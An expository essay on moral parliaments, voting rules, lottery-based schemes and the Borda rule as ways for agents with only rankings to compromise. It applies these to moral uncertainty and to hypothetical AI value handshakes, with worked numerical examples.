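# Moral parliaments, voting rules and bargaining as ways to compromise between agents without cardinal utilities

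## Agents that can rank outcomes but not measure them

Moral parliaments, voting rules and bargaining models are ways for parties with different aims to reach one decision. Economists and political theorists developed most of them for groups of people. Philosophers have since applied them to moral uncertainty, in which someone has to act without knowing which moral theory is correct, by giving each theory a vote. AI agents with different aims might also use them if they would rather adopt a joint policy than compete.

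If every party has a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes, there is a simpler way to compromise. The parties give each function a weight and choose the option with the largest weighted sum. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) observe in *Moral Uncertainty* that many social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, are drawn to such a sum when the available information permits it. That information is often missing. An ordinal agent can say which of two outcomes it prefers but not by how much, so it has no numbers to contribute to the sum.

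Among AI agents, the problem comes up most directly in the value handshake, an agreement by rivals to merge into, or jointly build, one agent that pursues a compromise between their aims. The entry *values handshakes* on the forum LessWrong takes its account from the essayist Scott Alexander, who imagines an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting another that wants thumbtacks. A war could destroy either of them, would use up resources on weapons, and might leave even the winner vulnerable to a third party. It would also be pointless if both could predict the winner. They could divide the territory, but Alexander thinks they would prefer to merge. If the paperclip AI had a 60 per cent chance of victory, both would rewrite themselves as a successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The successor could use each resource for whichever product it suited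 best, and outsiders would face a single opponent. Alexander does not specify what a 60–40 mix of two sets of values is. The natural reading is a weighted sum of two utility functions, which requires both agents to have one.

### Three agents and four outcomes

Suppose three agents, One, Two and Three, are considering a value handshake. One's favourite outcome is P, Two's is Q and Three's is R. All three rank a compromise, M, second. The agents have weights of 45, 35 and 20, which reflect their power. If they reach no deal, they fight, and the result is P with a probability of 45 per cent, Q with 35 per cent or R with 20 per cent. All three accept these odds.

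| Agent | Weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | P, M, Q, R |
| Two | 35 | Q, M, R, P |
| Three | 20 | R, M, Q, P |

All three agents are ordinal, so they can only rank the four outcomes. A weighted sum needs numbers, and the obvious way to get them from the rankings is to label each agent's favourite 3 and the others 2, 1 and 0 in order. M then has the highest total. But the labels 10, 2, 1 and 0 represent One's ranking equally well, because the order is the same. The table gives the totals, with weights as fractions of one, first when all three agents have the evenly spaced labels and then when a single agent's favourite is labelled 10 instead of 3.

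| Whose favourite has the label 10 | P | M | Q | R | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.35 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.95 | M |
| One's | 4.50 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.95 | P |
| Two's | 1.35 | 2.00 | 4.15 | 0.95 | Q |
| Three's | 1.35 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 2.35 | R |

The three rankings are the same in every row, yet each of the four options wins once. One could insist on evenly spaced labels, as the Borda voting rule in effect does, but that choice needs a defence, because nothing in the rankings favours it. If agents supply their own labels, each does best to write a very large number beside its favourite, and its rivals cannot accuse it of lying, because an ordinal agent has no true number to check against.

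### Scales and comparisons

MacAskill and colleagues distinguish scales by how much one can change the numbers without changing what they mean. On an ordinal scale, any strictly increasing transformation preserves their meaning, so 3, 2, 1, 0 and 10, 2, 1, 0 are equivalent. On an interval scale, only transformations of the form *ku* + *c*, with *k* positive, do so. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. If one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit, even though the two scales have different zeros and degree sizes. Cardinal utility is utility on an interval scale. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a fixed zero, so only multiplication by a positive *k* preserves meaning. A preorder has less structure than any of these because it can leave some pairs of options unranked.

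Even if each agent had cardinal utilities, their weighted sum would not yet be meaningful. Suppose One's utilities for P, M, Q and R are 1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0. The numbers 100, 90, 20 and 0 represent One equally well, but they would give One's preferences 100 times as much weight in the sum. The sum therefore also requires unit-comparability, which means that the difference between P and M for One can be meaningfully expressed as a multiple of the difference between Q and M for Two. It does not require comparing levels of utility between agents, because adding a constant to all of One's numbers raises every option's total equally. Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens averaging without a common unit to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

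### Where a cardinal scale comes from

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get cardinal utility out of nothing but comparisons, provided that the comparisons extend to lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a stated probability. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against the theory, uses its four axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
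- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if it ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good for it as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

An agent that satisfies all four behaves as if it had a utility function *u* and valued a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of *p* × *u*(*x*) over the possible outcomes *x*, where *p* is the probability of *x*. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

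To measure One's utility for M, set *u*(P) = 1 and *u*(R) = 0. Then offer One a choice between M for certain and a lottery that yields P with probability *p* and R otherwise, and raise *p* until One is indifferent. If that happens at *p* = 0.9, then *u*(M) = 0.9. One never has to state how strong its preferences are. MacAskill and colleagues apply the same reasoning to moral theories. Suppose that, on some version of utilitarianism, saving person A for certain is exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of saving both B and C and otherwise saving nobody. Then, on that theory, the difference in value between saving nobody and saving A equals the difference between saving A and saving both B and C.

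An agent can lack cardinal utilities in several ways. MacAskill and colleagues think that Kant's ethics is plausibly a merely ordinal theory. On their reading, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes no sense to ask which of the two differences is larger. They add that the theory violates at least continuity. If it is wrong to take any risk of murder, however small, to avoid a lie, then no gamble between murder and failing to help is exactly as good as lying, whatever the probabilities. Other views violate independence, because many people's intuitions about risky choices do so in the Allais paradox. An agent's ranking may also have gaps, where neither of two outcomes is better and they are not equal either. Or it may have a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, in which case the agent lacks even an ordinal scale. Tarsney's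 *Vive la Différence?* adds views with infinite values, views with several dimensions of value, and views that only sort options into permissible and impermissible.

Carr doubts that anyone should take a merely ordinal moral theory seriously. Suppose the options are to give $5,000 to a malaria charity, to give $4,999, or to bomb a school. A merely ordinal theory puts them in the right order, but it does not imply that bombing the school is much worse than either donation while giving a dollar less is only slightly worse than giving the full sum. Carr calls this absurd, and suspects that many supposedly ordinal theories have a rough cardinal structure, too coarse for exact numbers. This is a good objection to believing a merely ordinal theory, but it has less force against agents. Whether One has strengths of preference depends on how somebody built or trained it, and a system that only compares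 outcomes in pairs may have none.

### What a ranking can settle about a gamble

Without a deal, the agents face a lottery, so each has to compare a sure outcome with a gamble. Stochastic dominance lets an ordinal agent do this in some cases. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome in the agent's ranking, it gives at least as high a chance of getting that outcome or a better one, and for some outcome a higher chance. An agent without cardinal utility can prefer the dominating lottery because it has the higher expected utility under every assignment of utilities that respects the ranking.

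Two would rather fight than accept a deal that guarantees P, which it ranks last. Without a deal, Two has a 35 per cent chance of Q, its favourite, and a 55 per cent chance of R or better, and it cannot do worse than P. So fighting dominates P for Two. For the same reason, Three would also reject P, which it ranks last, and One would reject a deal that guarantees R, which it ranks last.

M is harder. The table shows One's chance, in per cent, of getting something at least as good as each outcome.

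| | P | M or better | Q or better | R or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M for certain | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No deal | 45 | 45 | 80 | 100 |

Having no deal is better in the column for P and worse in the next two, so neither option dominates, and One's ranking alone doesn't determine what One should do. If *u*(P) = 1, *u*(Q) = 0.2 and *u*(R) = 0, the fight is worth 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.52 to One. One should then take the compromise if *u*(M) is 0.9 and fight if it is 0.3, and both values fit the ranking P, M, Q, R. Two and Three are in the same position, since M rules out their favourite and guarantees their second choice. The rankings therefore show that all three could not agree on P or R as a sure outcome, but not whether anyone prefers the compromise to war.

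### Do language models have utilities?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether existing AI systems have consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. In larger models the fit was better, cycles were rarer (below 1 per cent in the largest), and the utilities of lotteries were closer to the expected utility of their prizes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices outside the fitting data across seven models, though the title suggests a gap between utilities and behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports few cycles and choices that respect stochastic dominance, but it finds violations of the rule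 that adding a third option should not shift the odds between two others. A good fit to a fixed list is a fairly weak test of consistency, however. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from the same list, wrote seven versions of each from least to most attractive, and checked whether a model chose the better versions at least as often against an unrelated outcome. GPT-5.4 kept the whole order in 41.3 per cent of cases, and in 58.6 per cent when it could reason first; the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better in both settings. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found that random noise around a single ranking cannot explain the cycles in seven open-weight models. A mixture of several consistent rankings, which they call a "parliament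 of thoughts", often predicted the choices better. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models put numbers on a person's preferences, rather than the models' own, about flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the numbers. An agent built on such a model could probably bring a usable ranking to a negotiation, at least over familiar outcomes, but its numbers would be less reliable.

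### Moral theories as voters

Philosophers of moral uncertainty ran into the same difficulty with theories in place of agents. MacAskill and colleagues begin with Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts and still does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The most popular proposal for such cases copies the treatment of ordinary risk. Give each theory *t* a credence cr(*t*), the probability that it is correct, let *u*ₜ(*a*) be how choiceworthy option *a* is on that theory, and choose the option with the greatest expected choiceworthiness:

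E(*a*) = Σₜ cr(*t*) × *u*ₜ(*a*)

Suppose Alice has 0.8 credence in a theory on which the meal is better by 1 unit and 0.2 credence in a theory on which the nets are better by 100 units. Weighted by her credences, the nets' advantage is 20 and the meal's is 0.8, so the nets win even though she thinks the meal is probably the better choice.

The formula is a sum weighted by credences, so it needs a value from each theory, and those values must share a unit. If Kant's theory is merely ordinal, there is no *u*ₜ to put in. Even two theories with cardinal scales may lack a common unit. Utilitarians hold that one ought to kill one person to save fifty, and defenders of a rights-based view hold that one must not, but it is hard to see how to settle which theory implies that more is at stake. James Hudson concluded from such problems that a morally uncertain person cannot hedge at all, and Edward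 Gracely advised acting on whichever theory is most likely to be right.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the right rule depends on the information available. When theories are cardinal and comparable, one should maximise expected choiceworthiness. When they are not, one can treat each theory as a voter whose preferences are its ordering of the options, and use a voting rule to decide how to act under moral uncertainty. Voting theory deals with ordinal preferences that cannot be compared between people, so its results carry over. Each theory's vote is weighted by one's credence in it.

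The analogy is imperfect because social choice theorists usually assume that all individuals supply the same kind of information, whereas a person may have some credence in a cardinal theory and some in an ordinal one. Similarly, an agent with precise utilities may have to deal with one that can only rank outcomes. Tarsney distinguishes three responses. The first adds structure to the less informative theories, for instance by turning ranks into scores. The second ignores any information the other theories provide beyond a ranking. The third combines similar theories first and then merges the results. He objects to the first because infinitely many numerical versions fit any one ranking and nothing in the theory favours one of them. He tentatively defends the third as the least bad.

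Under moral uncertainty, a theory's weight is a person's credence in it, while the weights of One, Two and Three come from what each could win in a fight. One, Two and Three also report their own rankings, so they can misreport them, and any of them can refuse the result and fight. Neither is possible for Kant's theory or utilitarianism, because the person who is unsure between them decides how both vote.

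## The moral parliament of Bostrom, Newberry and Ord

In the 2009 blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that someone unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. In his example, someone has 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise the sum of happiness. The egoist delegates would get their way on most issues, but the utilitarians could give up their influence on those issues in return for a concession on something they think especially important. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

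Under majority voting, ninety egoists in a parliament of a hundred could carry every motion and would have no reason to concede anything. Bostrom therefore added an "extra trick", which is to have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each action's chance equal to its share of the votes. An egoist then thinks that ten utilitarian votes create a 10 per cent chance of an unwelcome result, so it is worth offering the utilitarians something to change their votes. In fact the action with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to leave a moral decision to chance.

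Bostrom had been working on the idea with Toby Ord, who later wrote *Moral Uncertainty* with MacAskill and Bykvist, and he presented it as a metaphor that was not exactly correct. In a comment reproduced in a 2014 LessWrong thread, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he added that the delegates should not engage in blackmail, that he had no rule for setting the agenda, and that the model was far from complete. Twelve years after the post, Newberry and Ord (2021) gave a fuller version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They described a family of parliaments with different voting methods and tentatively preferred proportional chances voting.

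1. Each theory sends one delegate for every percentage point of credence.
2. The delegates negotiate. They may trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to vote for a compromise.
3. Each delegate casts one vote for one option.
4. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

Newberry and Ord give two reasons for the lottery. First, every vote adds to some option's chance of winning, whereas under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a group with more than half the delegates can dictate the outcome. Second, even a large majority has a reason to bargain with small minorities, because it does not want the draw to land on a ballot it strongly dislikes. Since the draw will sometimes land on such a ballot anyway, Newberry and Ord keep Bostrom's trick and replace the fourth step with a plurality count that the delegates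 do not know about. They concede that real delegates would work this out over time, but we can stipulate that imagined delegates do not.

### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the method with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pie would be best for her welfare and the curry worst. She divides her credence among four views. Human Welfare counts only human welfare, Vertebrate Welfare also counts animals such as pigs but treats clams' welfare as negligible, Animal Welfare counts all animals, and No Pork forbids eating pork. The table shows which dinners each view permits.

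| | Human Welfare (40 delegates) | Vertebrate Welfare (30) | Animal Welfare (10) | No Pork (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Newberry and Ord conclude that the parliament would most plausibly recommend the curry, though they acknowledge that the case has too little structure for a formal verdict. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, and the ten from Animal Welfare object about as strongly to the linguine. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, although few delegates rank it first. Because the delegates expect a lottery, those from Animal Welfare have a reason to talk others out of the linguine, and everyone except the Human Welfare delegates has a reason to talk others out of the pie.

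Several steps of this argument are informal. The table shows only what each view permits, so the strength of each view's objections is an extra assumption. The argument also identifies who would like to change other delegates' votes, but not what they could offer in return. Human Welfare ranks the curry last, so for its forty delegates any lottery with some chance of the pie or the linguine stochastically dominates the curry, and they have no reason to switch to it in this vote. If they stay with the pie, the curry needs 41 of the other sixty votes, which means all of Animal Welfare, all of No Pork and at least eleven delegates from Vertebrate Welfare. But Vertebrate Welfare prefers the linguine, and a delegate who switches from linguine to curry gives up some chance of a favourite dinner without reducing the pie's apparent chance of 40 per cent. Animal Welfare could offer votes on other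 motions in exchange for the switch, but this case has only one motion.

Linguine is an easier compromise to reach, because it is Vertebrate Welfare's favourite, Human Welfare's second choice and permissible to No Pork. For the parliament to choose the curry instead, Animal Welfare's strong objection to the clams has to influence the other ninety delegates, and the example includes no mechanism for that.

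The delegates' ignorance can also do harm. Suppose they make no deals and No Pork's delegates, who find linguine and curry equally acceptable, vote for the curry. The pie then gets 40 votes, and the linguine and curry get 30 each, so Kira eats the pie, although sixty delegates think it wrong. Those sixty could have prevented this by uniting behind either alternative, but they expected a random draw, in which uniting would not have lowered the pie's chance. Participants in the *Polymath-style attack* thread discussed this kind of failure and suggested putting only two options to each vote, or eliminating options in rounds.

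### Other rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord show that the main rival approaches to moral uncertainty are parliaments with different procedures. My Favourite Theory, on which one follows the theory with the highest credence, gives the largest party absolute power. In Kira's case the largest party is Human Welfare, which chooses the pie. The rule's verdict depends on how one divides up theories. Someone with 10 per cent credence in egoism and 9 per cent in each of ten varieties of utilitarianism would have to follow egoism, even if all ten varieties condemned the act it recommended. A parliament in which every delegate's vote counts avoids this problem, because the ninety utilitarian delegates would all vote against the act however they were divided into parties.

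My Favourite Option is the rule of doing whatever is most likely to be permissible. It corresponds to approval voting, where each delegate votes for every option it finds acceptable, provided that strategic votes and deals are banned. The pie gets 40 votes, the linguine 50 and the curry 30, so Kira orders linguine. This method ignores stakes, so a mild preference of Kira's for one dinner counts as much as the slaughter of a pig.

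Maximising expected choiceworthiness corresponds to range voting, in which delegates score every option and the one with the highest total wins, again without strategy or deals. The result depends on which scores the delegates are allowed to give. Suppose they score pie, linguine and curry as follows.

| View | Pie | Linguine | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Vertebrate Welfare | −100 | 2 | 1 |
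| Animal Welfare | −100 | −50 | 1 |
| No Pork | −100 | 0 | 0 |

If these numbers share a unit, the credence-weighted averages are −58.8 for the pie, −3.6 for the linguine and 0.8 for the curry, so the curry wins. If each view's numbers are instead rescaled so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, the averages are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.60, and the linguine wins. The winner changes only because the two versions compare theories differently.

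In the parliament Newberry and Ord prefer, delegates do not compare choiceworthiness across theories. A theory's power comes from its credence, so a theory on which everything is a catastrophe gains no extra influence. Under expected choiceworthiness, by contrast, a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person could dominate one's decisions even at a tiny credence. The parliament avoids this problem, but its choices can be cyclic, as majority votes can, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A.

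Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament finds compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose one theory scores option A at 10 and option B at 1, and another scores them at 1 and 10. They think an option that both theories find fairly good would be more appropriate than either. But if that option, C, scores 5 on both theories, a weighted sum never selects it. With equal weights A and B each come to 5.5, and with unequal weights one of them scores higher. Delegates who judge lotteries by expected value would not select C either. With fifty delegates on each side, voting for A and B gives an even lottery worth 5.5 to both sides, which is more than 5. If only some delegates switch to C, at least one side still loses expected value.

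The argument works better if C scores 6. With credences of 60 and 40, a weighted sum selects A over C, by 6.4 to 6. In the parliament, forty delegates from each side can agree to vote for C, giving it 80 of the 100 votes. This raises the larger side's expected score from 6.4 to 6.8 and the smaller side's from 4.6 to 5. So the parliament reaches some compromises that a weighted sum rejects, but showing this requires using the delegates' scores to evaluate lotteries.

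### One, Two and Three under the lottery

The same need for more than a ranking arises when One, Two and Three form a parliament with 45, 35 and 20 delegates. If they make no deal, each votes for its favourite, and the draw has the same odds as the fight. Each agent must again compare M with this gamble, and its ranking is not enough to do so. Suppose Two and Three, like One earlier, have a utility of 1 for their favourite, 0.2 for their third choice and 0 for their last. The gamble is then worth 0.52 to One, 0.39 to Two and 0.27 to Three. An agent gains from a unanimous deal on M only if its utility for M is higher than the gamble's value to it.

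A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* thread made the same point with two theories of equal credence that have opposite favourites and share a second choice. Their rankings stay the same in the following three cases, but the compromise changes. If the second choice is 99 per cent as good as the favourite for both, they should settle on it. If it is only 1 per cent better than the worst option, they should prefer an even draw between their favourites. If it is worth 90 per cent as much as the favourite to the first theory and 40 per cent as much to the second, they might agree to choose it with probability two thirds and otherwise take the second theory's favourite, which gives each 60 per cent of what it could gain.

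Suppose all three agents do prefer M to the gamble and promise to vote for it. If One then secretly votes for P, the draw has a 45 per cent chance of yielding P and a 55 per cent chance of yielding M. For One, that lottery stochastically dominates getting M for certain. Two and Three have the same reason to defect, and if everyone defects, they end up with the gamble again. We can tell from the rankings alone that each party gains by breaking the deal, but not whether the deal is worth making. We can stipulate that imagined delegates keep their promises, but rival agents would need verifiable votes or some way to bind themselves.

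The agents would also know the rules. If they believed that a lottery would decide, made no deal and then learned that P had won on a plurality, Two would find that its supposed 35 per cent chance of Q had been zero and that it had received its worst outcome. No agent would knowingly agree to this. If all three know that the option with the most votes wins, Two and Three can pass M together, since they hold 55 votes and both prefer it to P. But if One had 51 votes, it could impose P alone, and the other 49 votes would give no bargaining power. Bostrom's trick was meant to remove this threshold.

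The alternative is to actually hold the lottery. Every vote then has some value, but the joint agent will sometimes do what almost nobody wants. If a fourth agent has 2 per cent of the votes and the others all rank its favourite option last, that option still has a 2 per cent chance of winning each vote, and about an 87 per cent chance of winning at least once in a hundred separate votes. This may be tolerable for rivals whose only alternative is a fight with the same odds, because the lottery spares them the damage of war.

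After the draw, Two and Three would still rather fight than accept P, and One would still rather fight than accept R. So there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one agent would want to go back on the agreement, unless it had already given up the ability to fight or fighting had become worse for it than accepting the result.

A merger would not end the problem. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* thread reported that two workshops in Boston had failed to solve what they called ensemble stability. Suppose an AI whose values come from a parliament is about to build a more powerful successor, and someone proposes one that represents only some of the members. Those it would represent vote for it, and the rest vote against. One and Two, who hold 80 per cent of the votes, could exclude Three this way. Another participant replied that the members could agree in advance not to support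 such proposals, but doubted that all of them would sign. An agent that expects to be among the excluders has a reason not to sign.

### Lotteries that reward honesty

Rival agents may also misreport their rankings. Newberry and Ord say that one can stipulate this away for imagined delegates, as one stipulates their ignorance. For real voters, earlier theorems showed that a rule that picks one option from ranked ballots without using chance either invites misreporting, makes somebody a dictator or allows no more than two possible results. To see whether chance could help, the philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules that turn a set of rankings into a lottery over the options in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977). He called such a rule strategy-proof if no voter can raise its expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other ballots are and for any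 utility scale that fits the voter's true ranking. The definition suits ordinal agents because it does not depend on a particular scale.

Gibbard gave two simple examples of strategy-proof rules. The first draws a ballot at random and carries out its first choice. Only that ballot matters, so a voter does best to name its true favourite. The second draws two options at random and lets the voters choose between them by majority, so lying can only help the option that a voter likes less. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a probability mixture of rules that each either depend only on a single voter's ballot or always choose from one fixed pair of options.

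Drawing a ballot at random, also called random dictatorship, gives exactly the gamble between P, Q and R when the weights are 45, 35 and 20. M has no chance because no agent ranks it first. Even if each agent gives M a utility of 0.9, so that all three would be better off with M for certain, honest voting will not produce it.

Drawing pairs does better for M. M beats P by 55 to 45, Q by 65 to 35 and R by 80 to 20, so it wins whenever it is drawn, which happens in three of the six possible pairs. Q beats both P and R, and R beats P, so the chances are one half for M, one third for Q, one sixth for R and none for P. This might seem fair to everyone except One, but M's chance falls as the number of options rises. Adding two options that every agent ranks below all the others cuts M's chance to a third, and one time in fifteen the draw contains only those two, so the agents must carry out one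 of them.

Requiring that an option have no chance if everybody ranks some other option above it rules that out. Gibbard showed, crediting the result to Hugo Sonnenschein, that with three or more options the only strategy-proof rules left are random dictatorships, with any weights. Of these, only a fixed dictatorship meets a stricter requirement he also considered, that there should never be another lottery that every voter prefers. His proof uses a case like that of M. Suppose there are three options, and one voter's ballot is drawn with a probability of 45 per cent and somebody else's otherwise. The voter's favourite is everybody else's last choice, and everybody else's favourite is the voter's last choice. The draw cannot select the middle option, because it is nobody's favourite. But if all the voters give that option a utility of 0.6, they all prefer it to the draw, which is worth 0.45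 to the one voter and 0.55 to the rest.

Later work has ruled out some possible ways around the problem. Brandt, Lederer and Romen, in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, note that by Gibbard's theorem no strategy-proof lottery rule always elects an option that beats every other head to head, as M does. Gibbard's main result concerns rankings without ties, but Kira's No Pork delegates are indifferent between linguine and curry. For voters like them, *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker notion of strategy-proofness. Even if some utility scales are ruled out in advance, *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) shows that no strategy-proof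 and efficient rule can be significantly more decisive than drawing a ballot at random if voters may be almost indifferent between their first and second choices, which is when a compromise that everyone ranks second is most attractive.

Newberry and Ord note that their method is mathematically close to random dictatorship. They avoid the name because their delegates bargain before voting, so the ballot drawn may be for a compromise. Gibbard's guarantee of honest voting also does not carry over, because a delegate's vote now depends on its deals, and it can get better deals by overstating how much it dislikes the compromise.

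### A unanimous compromise with a lottery behind it

Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, propose a method that keeps the random ballot but allows a compromise to win. Each voter submits a consensus ballot and a fall-back ballot, each naming one option. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the option on a randomly drawn fall-back ballot wins.

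In their example, six of ten people favour the status quo, A, and four favour a motion, B. All ten think an amended motion, C, is almost as good as their favourite. If failing to agree leads to a majority vote, the six block C because they would win the vote for A. If it leads to a random ballot, blocking C gives them a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B, so they do better to accept C.

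The same rule removes the reason to break a deal. If Two and Three name M on their consensus ballots and One names P, One gets the gamble between P, Q and R. Under proportional chances voting, it would get P with a 45 per cent chance and M otherwise. An agent that prefers M to the three-way gamble therefore loses by defecting. Heitzig and Simmons also prove that a voter always does best to name its true favourite on the fall-back ballot.

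Heitzig and Simmons count all voters equally, but their rule can be fitted to One, Two and Three by drawing the fall-back ballots with probabilities of 45, 35 and 20 per cent. M can then win if each of the three finds it at least as good as the gamble and at least one finds it better. If One values M at only 0.3, which is less than the gamble is worth to it, One names something else and the gamble decides. Heitzig and Simmons prove that when some option is at least as good as the gamble for everyone and better for someone, the only stable outcomes are options that nobody likes less than the gamble, or mixtures of such options. No other lottery is better for someone than a stable outcome and worse for nobody. An outcome is stable if no group of voters can gain by coordinating a change of plan, even if its members can bind one another. The proof assumes that the voters know one another's preferences.

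The agents have to talk before they vote. If One names P, Two names Q and Three names R on their consensus ballots, no agent can bring about a consensus by changing its own ballot alone, so all three may be stuck with the gamble even though they all prefer M. They may also find more than one acceptable option. If One gives Q a utility of 0.7 and Three gives it 0.4, both prefer Q to the gamble, but they would still like the consensus to be M, while Two would like it to be Q. In one of Heitzig and Simmons's variants, voters also rate the options, and a consensus ballot drawn at random proposes one, which wins if everyone rates it at least as high as the gamble. Voters then have no reason to lie in their ratings, but they may have a reason to name a more extreme favourite on the fall-back ballot, to make the gamble less attractive to the others.

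The rule needs more information than a ranking but less than cardinal utility, since an agent has to compare M with only one particular lottery. Heitzig and Simmons let preferences over other lotteries be incomplete and do not require voters to maximise expected utility. They do require some consistency, for instance that a voter who prefers M to the lottery still prefers it when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. An ordinal agent could take part if it could reliably compare M with that one lottery.

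Unanimity also gives every agent a veto, however small its weight. Three would be foolish to block M if it values M at 0.9 and the gamble at 0.27, but it might threaten to do so to get a better compromise. The threat would work only if One and Two believed Three would carry it out. Bostrom stipulated that his delegates would not blackmail one another, but nothing in this voting rule prevents rival agents from doing so.

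Heitzig and Simmons also describe a version for partial consensus, in which voters state how large a coalition must be before they will join it. One and Two could accept M on the condition that at least 80 per cent of the votes support it. M would then have an 80 per cent chance and R a 20 per cent chance. One prefers this to the gamble only if its utility for M is above 0.65, rather than 0.52, because R takes the remaining chance. Three now has a reason to stay out, since it gets a 20 per cent chance of R and otherwise M, its second choice. One and Two can prevent this by insisting on 100 per cent, but then they are left with the gamble if Three really does dislike M.

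It is hard to predict how often everyone would agree. Heitzig and Simmons ran simulations in which voters and options had random positions in a space of policies, and a voter liked an option less the further away it was. In each case they looked for the option that the most voters preferred to the random ballot. In the results they tabulate, between 58 and 77 per cent of voters preferred it on average when there were three options, depending on the model, and between 78 and 100 per cent when there were 24. This suggests that agents who want a unanimous deal should try to invent more options, perhaps by adding payments to the losers, which Heitzig and Simmons also recommend.

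The strongest agent may not want such a rule. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) describes two further methods meant to give minorities an equal share of effective power even when voters act strategically. In a later experiment by Heitzig and colleagues (2024), participants divided real money, and a sizeable fraction chose a method that involved chance over plurality voting. Those in the majority, however, strongly preferred majoritarian rules. An agent with 51 per cent of the votes would presumably also prefer a majority vote if that were the alternative. But if the 51 per cent represents its chance of winning a war, a majority vote is not the alternative, and the agent would face the gamble anyway.

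## The Borda rule

A random ballot never selects M, because M is nobody's favourite, so the agents can reach it only by making a deal first. The Borda rule also gives credit for second and third places, so it can choose M without a deal or a lottery. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. In a 2016 article that became the basis of a chapter in *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill argued that someone unsure between merely ordinal moral theories should use the Borda rule.

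MacAskill and colleagues define the rule in two steps. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of available options that the theory ranks below it, minus the number that the theory ranks above it. To get the total for an option *a*, one multiplies its score on each theory *t* by one's credence in that theory and adds the results:

*S*(*a*) = Σₜ cr(*t*) × (options below *a* on *t* − options above *a* on *t*)

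The higher an option's total, the more appropriate it is.

If no theory ranks two options as equal, counting only the options below always gives the same order as the full score. Subtracting the number of options above matters when there are ties. Suppose a theory puts A first and B and C equal last. If we count only the options below, its scores add up to two, while those of a theory that ranks all three without ties add up to three. The first theory would lose influence just because it does not separate B from C. With the subtraction, each theory's scores add up to zero. The totals that follow count only the options below unless the text says otherwise.

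The book's main example is called Judge. Julia has to pass a verdict on Smith, who is accused of murder. She is very confident that he is innocent, but a crowd outside wants a conviction and will riot if she acquits him, killing several people. If she calls for a retrial, he will go free later, when a riot is much less likely. She divides her credence among three theories.

| Theory | Credence (%) | Ranking, best first |
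|---|---|---|
| A variant of utilitarianism | 35 | Guilty, retrial, innocent |
| A variant of common-sense morality | 34 | Retrial, innocent, guilty |
| A deontological theory | 31 | Innocent, retrial, guilty |

The retrial scores 35 × 1 + 34 × 2 + 31 × 1 = 134, the innocent verdict 96 and the guilty verdict 70. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both choose the guilty verdict, since the theory with the highest credence ranks it first. But Julia has 65 per cent credence in theories on which convicting Smith is the worst thing she could do. She is also certain that the retrial is at least second best, and thinks it almost as likely as the conviction to be best. None of this affects the other two rules' choices, which depend only on the option each theory ranks first.

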